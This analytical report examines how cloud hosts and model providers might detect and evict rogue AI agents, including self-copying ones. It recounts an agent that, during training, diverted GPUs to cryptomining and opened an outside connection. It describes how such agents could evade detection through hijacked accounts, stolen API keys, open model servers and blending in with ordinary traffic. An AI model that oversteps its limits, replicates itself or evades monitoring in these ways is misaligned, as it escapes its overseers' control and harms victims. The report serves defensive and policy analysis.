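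Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptomining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident and suspected a misconfigured network control or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

The team then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with the training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent itself had started the actions that caused the traffic. It had diverted some of the GPUs from training to mining. It had also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall's protection against incoming traffic. Its assigned tasks required neither action.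 *Let It Flow* describes the behaviour as a side effect of training, but doesn't say how much the agent mined or where any coins went.

The firewall's mining alert depended on the traffic, so it worked even though a language model had started the mining program. But the alert didn't show that an AI agent was responsible. The team learned that only from detailed logs of the agent's actions. A cloud provider without such logs would probably have mistaken the case for a hijacked account. It could still have stopped the mining, and if both were on the same machine, it might also have shut down the agent without knowing there was one.

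A rogue agent that mined cryptocurrency to cover its costs would run the same risk, and one that served a mining operation, like the agent Symantec described, might too. Detectors built for miners could therefore find some agents without new methods.

We can learn little from this case about agents that only run inference. If ROME had used the diverted GPUs to run another copy of a model, it would have had no reason to contact a mining pool. The firewall might still have flagged the probing of the internal network or the connection to the outside computer, which were suspicious regardless of what the GPUs were doing. But the inference itself would have been one more AI workload among the many already running on those servers.

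## Can a provider tell a rogue agent's inference from a customer's?

A provider that recognises a miner on a free CI service can evict it at once, because the service forbids mining no matter who does it. On a GPU cloud, many customers pay to run inference, so even a provider that could detect inference perfectly would have no way of telling which of those customers, if any, was a rogue agent.

### Which work the providers forbid

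GitHub's terms ban mining on its CI machines, along with any activity unrelated to building, testing or publishing the project's software. The second rule would cover most agents running there, whether or not anyone controlled them, so GitHub could evict one without deciding whether it was rogue. Inference alone would be weaker evidence of a violation, since AI developers often run a small model as part of a legitimate test.

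AWS requires written approval for mining but not for running language models, and it advertises machines for that purpose. Its acceptable-use policy, like those of other large clouds, forbids conduct such as fraud and breaking into other people's systems, which a customer can do with or without AI. To enforce such a rule, the provider has to find out what the customer is doing to other people, and it can learn little about that from the type of computation.

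Google's notebook service, Colab, bans mining, password cracking and making deepfakes for all users. Free users also may not control the machine remotely or work mainly through a web page instead of the notebook. Google added the web-page rule in 2023, when many free users were running image generators that way. An agent in a free notebook would probably break one of these rules, and Google could evict it for that reason alone. But Google lifts the remote-control and web-page rules for paying users. A provider loses little revenue by forbidding some AI work on a free service, while a GPU cloud that did the same would turn away its main business.

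### Why most alarms would be wrong

Suppose a company rents out 100,000 GPU machines, and rogue agents run on 10 of them. The base rate, meaning the share of all workloads that are rogue, is then 0.01%. Suppose also that the company has a detector that catches 99% of rogue agents and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. The share of its alarms that are right is:

(b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

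where b is the base rate, s the share of rogue work that the detector catches, and f the share of ordinary work that it wrongly flags. The detector would flag 9.9 of the 10 agents on average, but it would also flag 1% of the other 99,990 machines, which is about 1,000. Only about 1% of the alarms would be right.

A detector that caught all ten agents would do no better, because honest customers trigger nearly all the alarms. Reducing false alarms would help the company far more, as the table shows. The last row describes a CI service on which an illustrative 5% of 100,000 jobs are miners.

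| Service | Ordinary work wrongly flagged | Right alarms | Wrong alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU cloud, 10 rogue agents | 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| GPU cloud, 10 rogue agents | 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| GPU cloud, 10 rogue agents | 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| CI service, 5,000 miners | 1% | 4,950 | 950 | 84% |

A detector accurate enough to be useful against a common abuse is therefore nearly useless against a rare one. The example also favors the provider by assuming a detector that can tell rogue inference from honest inference, which nobody has published. The detectors that Rahman and Tajdari, and Gargiulo and Kulp, built sort machines by the kind of work they do. If 40,000 of the company's machines were running inference, a perfect detector of that type would flag all 40,000 to find ten agents.

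The figure of ten agents is also invented, and if the true number is zero, every alarm is false. If agents spread, more of the detector's alarms would be correct, but by then the provider would have missed the period when the agents are easiest to wipe out.

A second test could help. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 10 of the 1,000 wrongly flagged customers would fail both tests, along with nearly all the agents. Half of the remaining alarms would be right. Two tests of GPU activity probably wouldn't be independent, though, because a customer whose power use looks like an agent's is likely to have similar memory use. The second test has to use another kind of evidence, such as who is paying.

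### What a wrongful eviction costs

If a CI service wrongly stops a programmer's test job, the programmer can usually run it again and loses a few minutes. A company that rents GPUs to run a model may have thousands of users, who all lose the service when the machine stops. In May 2024, a configuration mistake led to the deletion of the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, according to a joint statement by UniSuper and Google Cloud. More than half a million members could not use their online accounts for about a week. Google had not suspected UniSuper of anything, but a mistaken eviction that wiped a customer's machines could do similar damage.

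Let p be the chance that an alarm is right, H the harm that a provider prevents by evicting a real rogue agent, and C the cost of evicting an honest customer. Immediate eviction makes sense if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

H only has to be about a fifth of C on the CI service in the table, but about 100 times C on the GPU cloud with a 1% false-alarm rate. If each wrongful eviction cost $10,000, the GPU company would impose costs of about $10 million on honest customers to remove ten agents, or $1 million per agent. That could be worth it to stop an agent from breaking into hospitals' computers, but not to stop one from writing product descriptions to pay for its compute, unless that agent was likely to do something much worse later.

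Short of eviction, the provider could ask the customer to explain the work, or stop the account from adding machines until somebody has reviewed it. A limit on new machines would slow an agent trying to spread within the account, and most honest customers would hardly notice it. But these measures take time, and at the success rate in the Palisade experiment, a provider has about 2.7 hours to evict a self-copying agent before it replaces itself. An honest customer who is asleep in another time zone may take longer than that to reply.

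### Checking work against a declaration

Instead of guessing what is normal, a provider could ask customers to declare what each machine will do and then look for anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a check of this kind. Kimpson, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had international agreements on AI in mind, under which the operator of a data centre might declare that its GPUs only run inference while secretly using them for training. The check works in four steps:

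1. An inspector clamps a probe around a GPU's power cable and records the current while the GPU does its declared work. Here that meant reading prompts, generating text and standing idle.
2. A program divides the recording into five-second windows and learns what declared work looks like. It needs no examples of training.
3. The inspector uses further recordings of declared work to set a threshold, so that the program would flag about 5% of their windows.
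4. During monitoring, an alarm starts when the program flags three out of five consecutive windows.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one Nvidia H200. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained undeclared training, including training disguised in five ways it had not encountered before. In a continuous test, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting five seconds to four minutes, within declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

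It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. But one alarm is far too few to estimate the rate reliably, and the GPU was idle for most of those hours. Less than half an hour of the test recordings came from declared text generation, and it raised no alarms in that time. The true rate on busy machines could be much lower or much higher.

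For a provider looking for rogue agents, the main weakness is that the monitor, however accurate, detects only whether work differs from what the tenant declared. In Kimpson's test, undeclared non-AI work kept it in alarm 99.8% of the time, though nobody was training anything. Kimpson tested only hidden training, but the design implies that a rogue agent running on an account declared for inference would pass, because the declaration would be true. The monitor might detect a tenant switching to a very different model, but Kimpson used a single small one, with 168 million parameters, and didn't test this.

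Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat limiting training and limiting inference as separate tasks. They observe that limits on training become less relevant if dangerous systems already exist. This applies to a rogue agent because its model is already trained.

A declaration could still expose an agent on a hijacked machine. If the owner had declared that a GPU was for rendering films, or that it would be idle over the weekend, the agent's inference would not match the declaration. A monitor as fast as Kimpson's would flag the mismatch long before the owner saw the bill.

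Such a monitor would also flag honest customers, because their workloads change. A customer who tried out a new model might look as suspicious as an intruder. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. When the recordings lacked prompt reading, the monitor flagged every window of it. In a smaller check, a monitor using a reference recorded over a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

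Other failures are harder to notice. With one faulty combination of recordings, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it seemed to be working perfectly. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be forbidden. On a rented machine, however, the tenant decides what runs during the recording. If an agent had rented the machine, the provider would be recording the agent's activity as its example of normal work.

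As Kimpson points out, abnormal behaviour is hard to spot when the range of permitted behaviour is open-ended. A CI service has a narrower range because, under its terms, every job is in effect supposed to be a software test. But customers rent from a GPU cloud because they can run whatever they like.

### Evidence about the customer

If a rogue agent's inference looks like anyone else's, the provider has to look at the account behind it. An identity check suits this problem in one respect, because the provider can use it to look for a person responsible for the agent. Sometimes the provider will find one even though the agent is rogue, because a customer may have started it honestly and lost control of it. The provider can then contact that customer, who will probably want to help.

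Identity checks are also easy to weaken. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) lists shell companies, which hide a business's real owner, and virtual private networks, which hide a customer's location. Tan was writing about Chinese companies that rent American chips, but a rogue agent with a human accomplice could use the same methods, and an agent in a hijacked account does not face the check at all.

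Which evidence helps therefore depends mainly on whose account the agent uses:

| Evidence | Agent with its own account | Agent in a hijacked account |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Needs a false identity or a willing person | The owner's identity is genuine |
| Payment | Stolen cards lead to disputed charges; earned money leaves no such sign | The owner's card works until the owner notices the bill |
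| Change in use | A new account has no history to compare | GPUs may appear on an account that never used any |
| The customer's explanation | The agent or its accomplice can supply one | The owner can say that the work isn't theirs |
| Complaints from victims | Point to the machine, if the agent harms anyone | Point to the machine, if the agent harms anyone |

Sudden GPU use on a quiet account is probably the best of these signs. Suppose half of the ten agents in the base-rate example were on accounts with a sudden jump in GPU use, compared with one honest customer in 500. If the company acted only when the detector flagged an account that also had such a jump, and the two signals were independent, it would act against about five agents and two honest customers. About 70% of its alarms would be right, but it would miss the other five agents. The figures are invented, but they show how a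 fairly crude fact about an account can help more than a large improvement in the detector.

Checking such an alarm also takes little effort. A message to the company's usual contact might have stopped the intruder whom Brucato and Clark observed from starting an expensive GPU machine. The message has to go to an address the intruder can't change, since someone with administrator privileges may control the account's contact details. This check would not work on an agent with its own account, because the agent would be answering questions about itself.

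Complaints from victims avoid the base-rate problem almost completely. A company under attack can often see the network address of the attacking machine and report it to the provider that owns the address. The provider then has evidence of forbidden conduct by a particular tenant, and doesn't need to know whether the attacker is a person, a script or an agent. But complaints tend to come late. Companies often take days to notice an intruder, and a self-copying agent could have moved many times by then. Complaints also don't help against an agent that supports itself with honest work, since nobody has a reason to complain about it.

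Providers could also warn one another. A company that had evicted an agent might know its payment details, the email addresses it used and the other machines it had contacted, which could help a competitor find the next copy. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars a provider from disclosing the contents of a customer's files and messages to anyone. But it allows a provider to share other customer records with another company, unless a contract or a different privacy law forbids it. The provider can give those records to the government only with legal process or under an exception, such as an emergency that threatens life.

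A bill introduced in June by two members of Congress would loosen the restriction on reports to the government. The Cloud Security Act, described in *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026), would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Department of Commerce if the customers were associated with adversaries of the United States. A provider that wanted to report a rogue agent with no such connection would still have to rely on the existing exceptions.

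### What privacy and encryption hide

The text an agent reads and writes would be the most revealing evidence. Its instructions, notes and commands might show that it was opening accounts for copies of itself or breaking into someone's network. Some of that text sits in the machine's memory, where a provider could in principle read it. According to Tan, cloud companies generally say they don't monitor their customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical ability.

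They have good reasons for this. Hospitals, banks and law firms run models on confidential documents, and many would leave a provider that read those documents. Under European data protection law, a cloud company that handles personal data for a customer may normally use it only as the customer has instructed. A memory scan for miners is much less intrusive, because nobody reads the customer's documents. Once someone had discovered a rogue agent, a provider could scan for it in the same way, by looking for patterns such as the agent's instructions. The scan would find exact copies of that agent, but not an agent that nobody had seen before.

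Even with the full text, a provider might not be able to tell a rogue agent from a customer's. Many companies run agents that write code, send messages and rent machines. A rogue agent's notes could look much the same, with nothing to show that the person who once gave the orders had gone.

Some customers also rent machines that the provider can't look into. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, from the H100 onwards, have a confidential mode that makes this possible. The CPU encrypts the tenant's main memory, the hardware encrypts data travelling between the CPU and the GPU, and the GPU blocks outside access to its own memory. As a result, the provider's staff and software can't read the model, the prompts or the replies. Honest customers want this protection for the same reasons a rogue agent would, so a provider can't treat its use as evidence of wrongdoing.

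A provider can still see how much power an encrypted machine draws, how much data it sends, which addresses it contacts and who pays for it. A probe like Kimpson's would work equally well with or without encryption. But even on an unencrypted machine, a provider can't count on getting all the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. On many GPU clouds the tenant's own operating system controls the GPU, so some readings are available only through software that the tenant runs.

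### Rules on identifying cloud customers

The law requires banks to identify their customers. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a similar rule for cloud companies, following an executive order from 2021. American providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers when they opened an account and while they kept it. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the proposal as not enacted. Even if enacted, it would not have required checks on customers who were American or convincingly claimed to be.

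Export controls have since become the main route to such checks. For years they hardly affected cloud services, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs them, concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have tightened the controls worldwide, but the next administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It later applied many of the rule's customer checks anyway, country by country or deal by deal, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

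A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on buying chips, according to BIS (2026). Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule as requiring data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers".

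Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule's licence requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters and whether the computing exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so reaching the threshold would take about 760 H100s, which would cost roughly $16 million a year to rent at $2.40 an hour each. Wijk's hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters needs only 160 H100s, and the 27-billion-parameter model needs one. An agent also has no headquarters. A data centre that investigates its customers' ownership to comply with the rule might come across a suspicious shell company, but the rule doesn't require it to check what a small tenant is running or who controls it.

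BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, so the details may change. Congress is also considering broader powers. The Remote Access Security Act, which had passed the House but not the Senate when Tan wrote in May 2026, would treat remote access to chips as an export. If BIS issued rules under it, cloud companies would have to verify that their buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed. Those checks could apply to data centres inside the United States, which export controls on chips mostly don't cover, but they would also be designed to keep out particular countries and companies. For now, providers largely decide for themselves whether to identify someone renting a single GPU.

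### The case for examining every GPU customer

The task looks hopeless in the base-rate example partly because the example assumes that a provider can only judge GPU customers automatically, as it would users of a free service. PURPLEURCHIN opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute, too many for any company's staff to interview every account holder. GPU machines are scarcer than free accounts and cost far more, and the provider bills somebody for each one.

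Suppose reviewing a customer takes an employee an hour and costs $100. Morin estimated that a free GitHub account cost its provider about $15 a month, so one review would cost nearly seven times as much as a month of the account. A machine with eight H100s at $2.40 an hour each brings in about $14,000 a month, and the review would cost less than 1% of that. For a single H100, it would cost about 6% of the monthly revenue.

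Reviewing the alarms would be affordable too. In the base-rate example, spending an hour on each of the roughly 1,010 alarms would cost $101,000, which is what 100,000 single-H100 machines earn in about 25 minutes. If 99% of the alarms are false, the company wastes some staff time but harms no one, as long as it investigates before it evicts. A large share of false alarms is therefore a strong objection to automatic eviction but a much weaker one to human review.

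The company can also narrow the search. Suppose 90,000 of its machines belong to large customers with long contracts, whose staff it knows, and all ten agents are among the other 10,000. If the company ran the same detector on only those 10,000, it would get about 110 alarms, and 9% of them would be right. A reviewer could look at the newest accounts first, ask for a video call or a business registration, and compare the answers with the customer's payments and network traffic. An agent might pass some of these checks, but each one would give it another chance to make a mistake.

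This argument is convincing for large machines on new accounts. It is weaker for rented gaming cards, which can run a small model but earn the provider too little to pay for an hour's review. It also assumes that the agent is an unfamiliar customer. If the agent had hijacked a well-known company's account, it would be running on some of the 90,000 machines that the provider had decided not to examine, and probably only a change in the account's behaviour or a complaint would expose it. And if a reviewed customer is a registered business that pays its bills, explains its work plausibly and has drawn no complaints, the provider has no grounds to evict it, even if the agent alone runs the business.

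## What changes if the agent calls someone else's model instead of running its own?

An agent that calls a hosted model doesn't need its own GPU, so it avoids the quotas, rental costs and customer vetting that hinder a self-hosting agent. It can run on the same small machines that miners used. But it depends on a second company, which receives the text of every request and can refuse to answer.

### The parts of an API-dependent agent

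OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became very popular in early 2026, is a good example. It connects a language model to persistent memory, tools, scheduling and messaging, according to *Agents of Chaos*, a study of OpenClaw agents that ran in February 2026. Each step of such an agent's work goes roughly like this:

1. The harness starts because a timer has gone off or a message has arrived.
2. It combines the agent's instructions, notes and latest messages into one text and sends this to the model's provider, with a key that identifies an account.
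3. The provider's GPUs run the model, which produces either a reply or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command.
4. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends the text to the provider again.

The weights and the KV cache never leave the provider's data centre, and very little of the rest is unique to the agent. *Personality self-replicators*, a March 2026 essay by eggsyntax, puts the files that define a particular OpenClaw agent at about 50 KB. The harness is much bigger, with some 8,000 files, but anyone can download it. Over a slow home connection with an upload speed of 10 megabits a second, even a megabyte of notes would take less than a second to copy, while a terabyte of weights would take more than nine days.

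An agent that calls someone else's model is at least as easy to host as a miner in almost every way. It doesn't need the 2 GB dataset that RandomX builds, and its processor is mostly idle because the harness spends most of its time waiting for the model's replies. The free machines that PURPLEURCHIN used would be more than enough. If a replacement took two minutes to install, an agent evicted every hour could still work about 97% of the time.

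Some measures that hurt miners would also have less effect on such an agent. GitHub's 2,000 free minutes a month are worth about four cents to a miner, because a miner's income depends directly on its running time. An agent might get a good deal of work done in the same time, which comes to more than an hour a day. Li and colleagues made mining unprofitable by inserting short delays into CI jobs, but these would barely slow an agent that already waits several seconds for each reply from the model.

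The agent's main expense is the model. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an official price of $1.12 per million input tokens for GLM, a family of Chinese open-weight models. An agent that sent 100,000 tokens 500 times a day would use 50 million tokens and pay $56, about the price of renting an H100 for a day. An agent that sent 10,000 tokens 100 times a day would pay $1.12. Many providers charge less for text they have just processed, so the real bills could be lower.

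### How such an agent could spread

eggsyntax argued that this kind of agent could copy itself without much skill. It would upload its text files to a new server, download the harness and start it, all of which the models of March 2026 could already do. Paying for the copy would be harder. Free hosting or a payment card that its user had given it might be enough at first, but later the agent would have to raise money. People were already experimenting with agents that took odd jobs, bet on prediction markets or issued cryptocurrency tokens. Many of these experiments failed, but some succeeded.

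Anyone who wanted to stop the agent would first have to notice it. If it did no visible harm, eggsyntax wrote, it would be "just another cloud-hosted web app that makes LLM calls" (an LLM is a large language model). Once someone had noticed it, three kinds of company could act:

| Company | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's host | Shut down the machine | It has to find the machine, and a network with no central operator may have nobody to do this |
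| The model's provider | Refuse the agent's requests | The agent can switch to another provider or another model |
| A payment company | Block the agent's card or account | Cryptocurrency is harder to block, and new tokens are easy to issue |

The essay was prompted partly by a project that claimed to offer hosting to agents with no central operator running it. eggsyntax thought the project was probably a scam, but that a working version might appear within a year.

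An agent can also edit its own instructions, so its copies may diverge. Copies with changes that help them last and spread will make up a growing share of the population, even if nobody planned those changes. For this reason, eggsyntax urged hosts, model providers and financial companies to prepare before such agents became common.

Nobody has published measurements of how fast an API-dependent agent could copy itself in the wild. Suppose an attempt takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. Providers would then have to evict each copy within 20 minutes to keep the replacement ratio below one, compared with 2.7 hours for the self-hosting agent in the Palisade experiment.

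eggsyntax later added a note crediting RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's set of tests, which had included an "API only" case almost a year earlier. A former employee of the institute commented that staff had analysed such agents internally but had published little discussion of them. An agent of this type can skip the test's step of obtaining the weights, but it still has to find money and machines and keep itself running.

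### Objections to the argument

One reader of *Personality self-replicators* thought cost would hold these agents back, because an effective agent needed a leading model that could handle long texts, and doubted that scams and disreputable API services could support many of them. The reader had also run an OpenClaw agent and found it passive, as it kept asking for permission even when its user wanted it to go ahead. Even a deliberate attempt to set up a self-perpetuating agent would fail, the reader believed, because the leading models were capable enough but not inclined to behave that way.

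The reader expected this to change in six to nine months, by December 2026 at the latest, once open-weight models had caught up with the leading models of March. Users can remove the safety training from an open-weight model, so its unwillingness offers less protection. The best open-weight models trail the leading ones by some months, so they have probably matched the March models or come close.

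Another reader pointed out that agents often failed the tests websites use to keep out automated sign-ups. Those failures would delay an agent trying to open its own accounts but would not reliably stop it. PURPLEURCHIN's operators had software that opened accounts automatically years before capable agents existed, and an agent could use similar software.

A third objection was that agents would leave a trail through their cryptocurrency payments and the volume of their activity. eggsyntax replied that model providers together handled tens of trillions of tokens a day, and that successful agents would try to blend in. A provider that knew a phrase used by only one agent could easily find that agent's copies, but discovering such a phrase would be hard. eggsyntax didn't address the payments, which investigators can often trace even if they can't block them.

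eggsyntax didn't regard these agents as the worst case, and considered agents that carry their own model the graver risk. Models able to steal their own weights and run them elsewhere would have to be very capable, perhaps enough to threaten human control, and no model provider could cut them off. API-dependent agents would be more like computer viruses, which are costly and persistent without endangering civilisation. The essay's example is Emotet, a malicious program whose servers police from eight countries seized in 2021. It was spreading again within a year.

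In the comments, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 at below 20%, leaving out scams that people start.

### The model's provider as a second control point

Miners also depended on an outside service, the mining pool, which could in principle have refused their work. But a pool received only hashing results and a payment address, and it took a fee from every reward, so its operators had little reason to check whose machine had done the hashing.

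A model's provider has more reason than the machine's host to refuse a customer, because its own model may be helping to break into someone's computer. The harness also has to send the provider the agent's instructions and the results of its actions, because the model needs both to generate the next action. This text would be the most useful evidence for telling a rogue agent from an honest one, and the host can't read it because the traffic is encrypted.

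If 100 copies of an agent share one account with a model provider, the provider can also cut them all off from the model at once by closing that account. A host would have to find each copy separately, and would probably miss at least one even with a 99% chance of finding each. The provider loses this advantage if each copy has its own account.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That was nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) shows 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) shows 1.1 million for the second half of 2024.

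The latest figure works out to about 63,000 bans a day. At that rate, PURPLEURCHIN's 130,000 accounts, which the group built up over more than three years, would equal about two days of bans. But the totals include every kind of violation, even use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. They don't show how many of the banned accounts belonged to agents or how many abusive accounts Anthropic missed. The jump in 2026 could reflect more users, more abuse or better detection.

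Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two ways of finding abuse, automatic detection and reports from users. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported that since April 2026 Anthropic has also asked for government identification and a live selfie in a small number of cases where an account's activity suggests fraud or abuse. This check is stronger than GitLab's card check, and most honest customers never face it because it applies only to suspicious accounts.

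A provider that bans so many accounts will sometimes ban the wrong person. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, about 4% of those appealed. It may have made more mistakes than that, since some people it wrongly banned may not have appealed. A wrongful ban can do more damage to a business whose product relies on the model than to someone who uses a chatbot at home.

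### Stolen access to hosted models

The provider has less control when an agent uses somebody else's account. Criminals already trade in such access. In May 2024, Sysdig described intruders who had stolen cloud credentials and used a script to test them on ten AI services. The intruders appeared to be planning to sell access to the models while the account owners paid, a practice Sysdig called "LLMjacking".

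Sysdig also estimated the most that one victim could lose in a day. The stolen account could process up to 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens:

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

This is a worst case calculated from the account's limits and 2024 prices, not an actual bill. Still, it shows why a thief might prefer a model account to a mining machine. Other people will pay for access to a model, whereas PURPLEURCHIN's free accounts earned about two cents each.

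The trade has grown since then. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, described a campaign whose operators looked for poorly protected AI services, tested the quality of their access and resold it for PayPal or cryptocurrency payments. "LLMjacking is the new cryptomining," she wrote. The comparison fits the thieves' business model, but an agent can also use a stolen key directly to call the model it runs on, whereas mined coins would only help it pay for computing.

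Pogorelec reported on a study in which the security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. One seller offered an automated hacking tool that ran on stolen keys from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the keys' owners would pay for its attacks. A reseller advertised GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens, less than a twentieth of the official price. At that rate, the agent with the $56 daily bill would pay $2.65. The cost objection to eggsyntax's argument is therefore weaker for an agent that buys from such sellers.

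A reseller can also protect its customers from eviction. When a model provider closes one stolen account, the reseller can send its customers' requests through another, and an agent among those customers may be interrupted for only a few seconds. The provider can still read the requests, but the account is in the name of the company it was stolen from. The provider has to cancel the stolen key without shutting that company out.

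How much a cloud company can read depends on its service and the customer's settings. In the 2024 case, AWS's standard activity log recorded calls to the model but not the prompts or replies. Customers had to turn on a separate log to keep those. A customer investigating a strange bill can read them only if that log was already on when the calls were made.

### Models that nobody is guarding

An agent can avoid the large providers if it finds a model server that someone has left open to the internet. Many people run open-weight models on their own hardware with Ollama, a free program. Some make the server reachable from the internet without a password, so anyone who finds it can use the model at the owner's expense.

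*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes someone who used such a server, an open Ollama server that Sysdig could observe, to run an automated attack tool. The tool sent requests over about eight and a half hours on June 12 and 13, 2026, and returned for three more sessions on June 14. The model made the decisions at each stage, from identifying a target's software to planning how to get in. A person was still developing the tool, and all of its targets were on private practice networks. Clark wrote that its purpose was unclear and might have been legitimate, although using the server without permission was still illegal.

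The operator of a model server can learn a lot from the requests it receives. In this case, the tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could reconstruct its design and watch the developer add and rewrite stages during the day. A commercial provider that received the same requests could have done this too. But the typical owner of an open server doesn't inspect the requests, and Clark noted that such an owner would see only a busier machine and an open connection.

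The tool also requested at least seven models from the server, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Ollama can't provide. Clark concluded that the tool's developer had built it to work with interchangeable models and had pointed it at a free server. An agent's harness could switch models just as easily, though a weaker model might do the work badly.

Clark put the number of open Ollama servers at roughly 175,000. That figure comes from *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, and the internet-scanning company Censys, which The Hacker News (2026) reported in January. The study counted 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days, but they were not all available at the same time, and 36% were seen only once. A core of about 23,000 generated most of the activity, and a group of about 5,000 was online 87% of the time on average.

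Most of the servers ran small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the model files used 4-bit quantisation. An agent that relied on open servers would therefore have an unreliable connection and a weak model. It might manage simple work, or use an open server temporarily after losing a better account.

No company can switch off all these servers, because they are spread over thousands of networks. SentinelOne classified about 32% of them, or some 56,000, as being at the largest cloud companies. Those companies could search their own networks for open model servers and warn the customers who run them. Another 32% were on telecom and residential networks, where the internet provider may have no right to touch the machine and the owner may not know there is a problem.

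Attackers now use cheap models in real attacks as well as experiments. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI. It attributed their speed and low cost to hacking software used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Johnson (2026) in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Johnson also reports that, at a hacker conference the week before, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an agent needed only rudimentary instructions to find and exploit a weakness within 90 minutes.

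People chose the targets and started the software in these cases. The attacks are good evidence that an agent can do harmful work without the newest commercial model, but little evidence about whether it could earn enough to cover its own costs for months. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC also found the activity noisy and easy to detect, but warned that future tools might be quieter. An agent that made its money honestly would already be quieter, because it wouldn't attack anyone.

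### What the machine's host can notice

eggsyntax recommended that hosts look for servers that make frequent calls to model providers and check those servers for signs of danger. The method resembles AWS's alert for machines that contact mining pools. The large model providers have well-known addresses, so a host could build a similar alert without reading any traffic.

A connection to a mining pool is suspicious because few customers have a good reason for one, but ordinary software now calls models to answer customers' questions, translate documents or review code. Suppose a host has a million small machines, a tenth of them call models, and ten hold rogue agents. An alert on model calls would flag 100,000 machines to find the ten. GPU clouds have the same base-rate problem, but here the host earns too little from each machine to pay for a human review. The alert would also miss agents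 that reached their model through a reseller or an open server with an unfamiliar address.

The pattern of calls may be more useful to a host than their number. A web application usually calls a model after a visitor asks for something, so traffic comes in before the call goes out. An agent working through its own task list may call a model all day without any visitors. Honest customers also run scheduled jobs and agents, so this pattern would not justify an eviction, but it could help a host decide which accounts to examine first.

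Calls to a model are more suspicious when they come from a machine that has no reason to make them. If a company's old file server suddenly starts sending requests to a model provider every few seconds, the host can ask the owner about it, as it could if GPUs appeared on an unused account. On a free tier, the host could forbid unattended agents altogether without losing revenue. That rule would be like the ban on mining, and the host could enforce it without deciding whether an agent was rogue. But it would also turn away students and hobbyists who use free machines to try out agents, as earlier restrictions turned away honest users of free CI services.

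A host would do best with help from the model's provider. When the provider bans an account because its requests show an agent breaking into computers or opening accounts for its own copies, the provider usually knows the network address those requests came from. It could give the address to the host, which could then check that machine and any others on the same account. American law generally allows the provider to share the address as long as it leaves out the contents of messages. The host would then have evidence about one machine and wouldn't need to search through 100,000 legitimate ones.

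The two companies would also have to act at about the same time. If only the host acts, the agent can start again elsewhere from a saved copy of its 50 KB of text, using the same key. If only the model's provider acts, the harness keeps running and can try another key or another model. If both acted together, the agent would need a new machine, new access to a model, and something still running elsewhere to connect the two.
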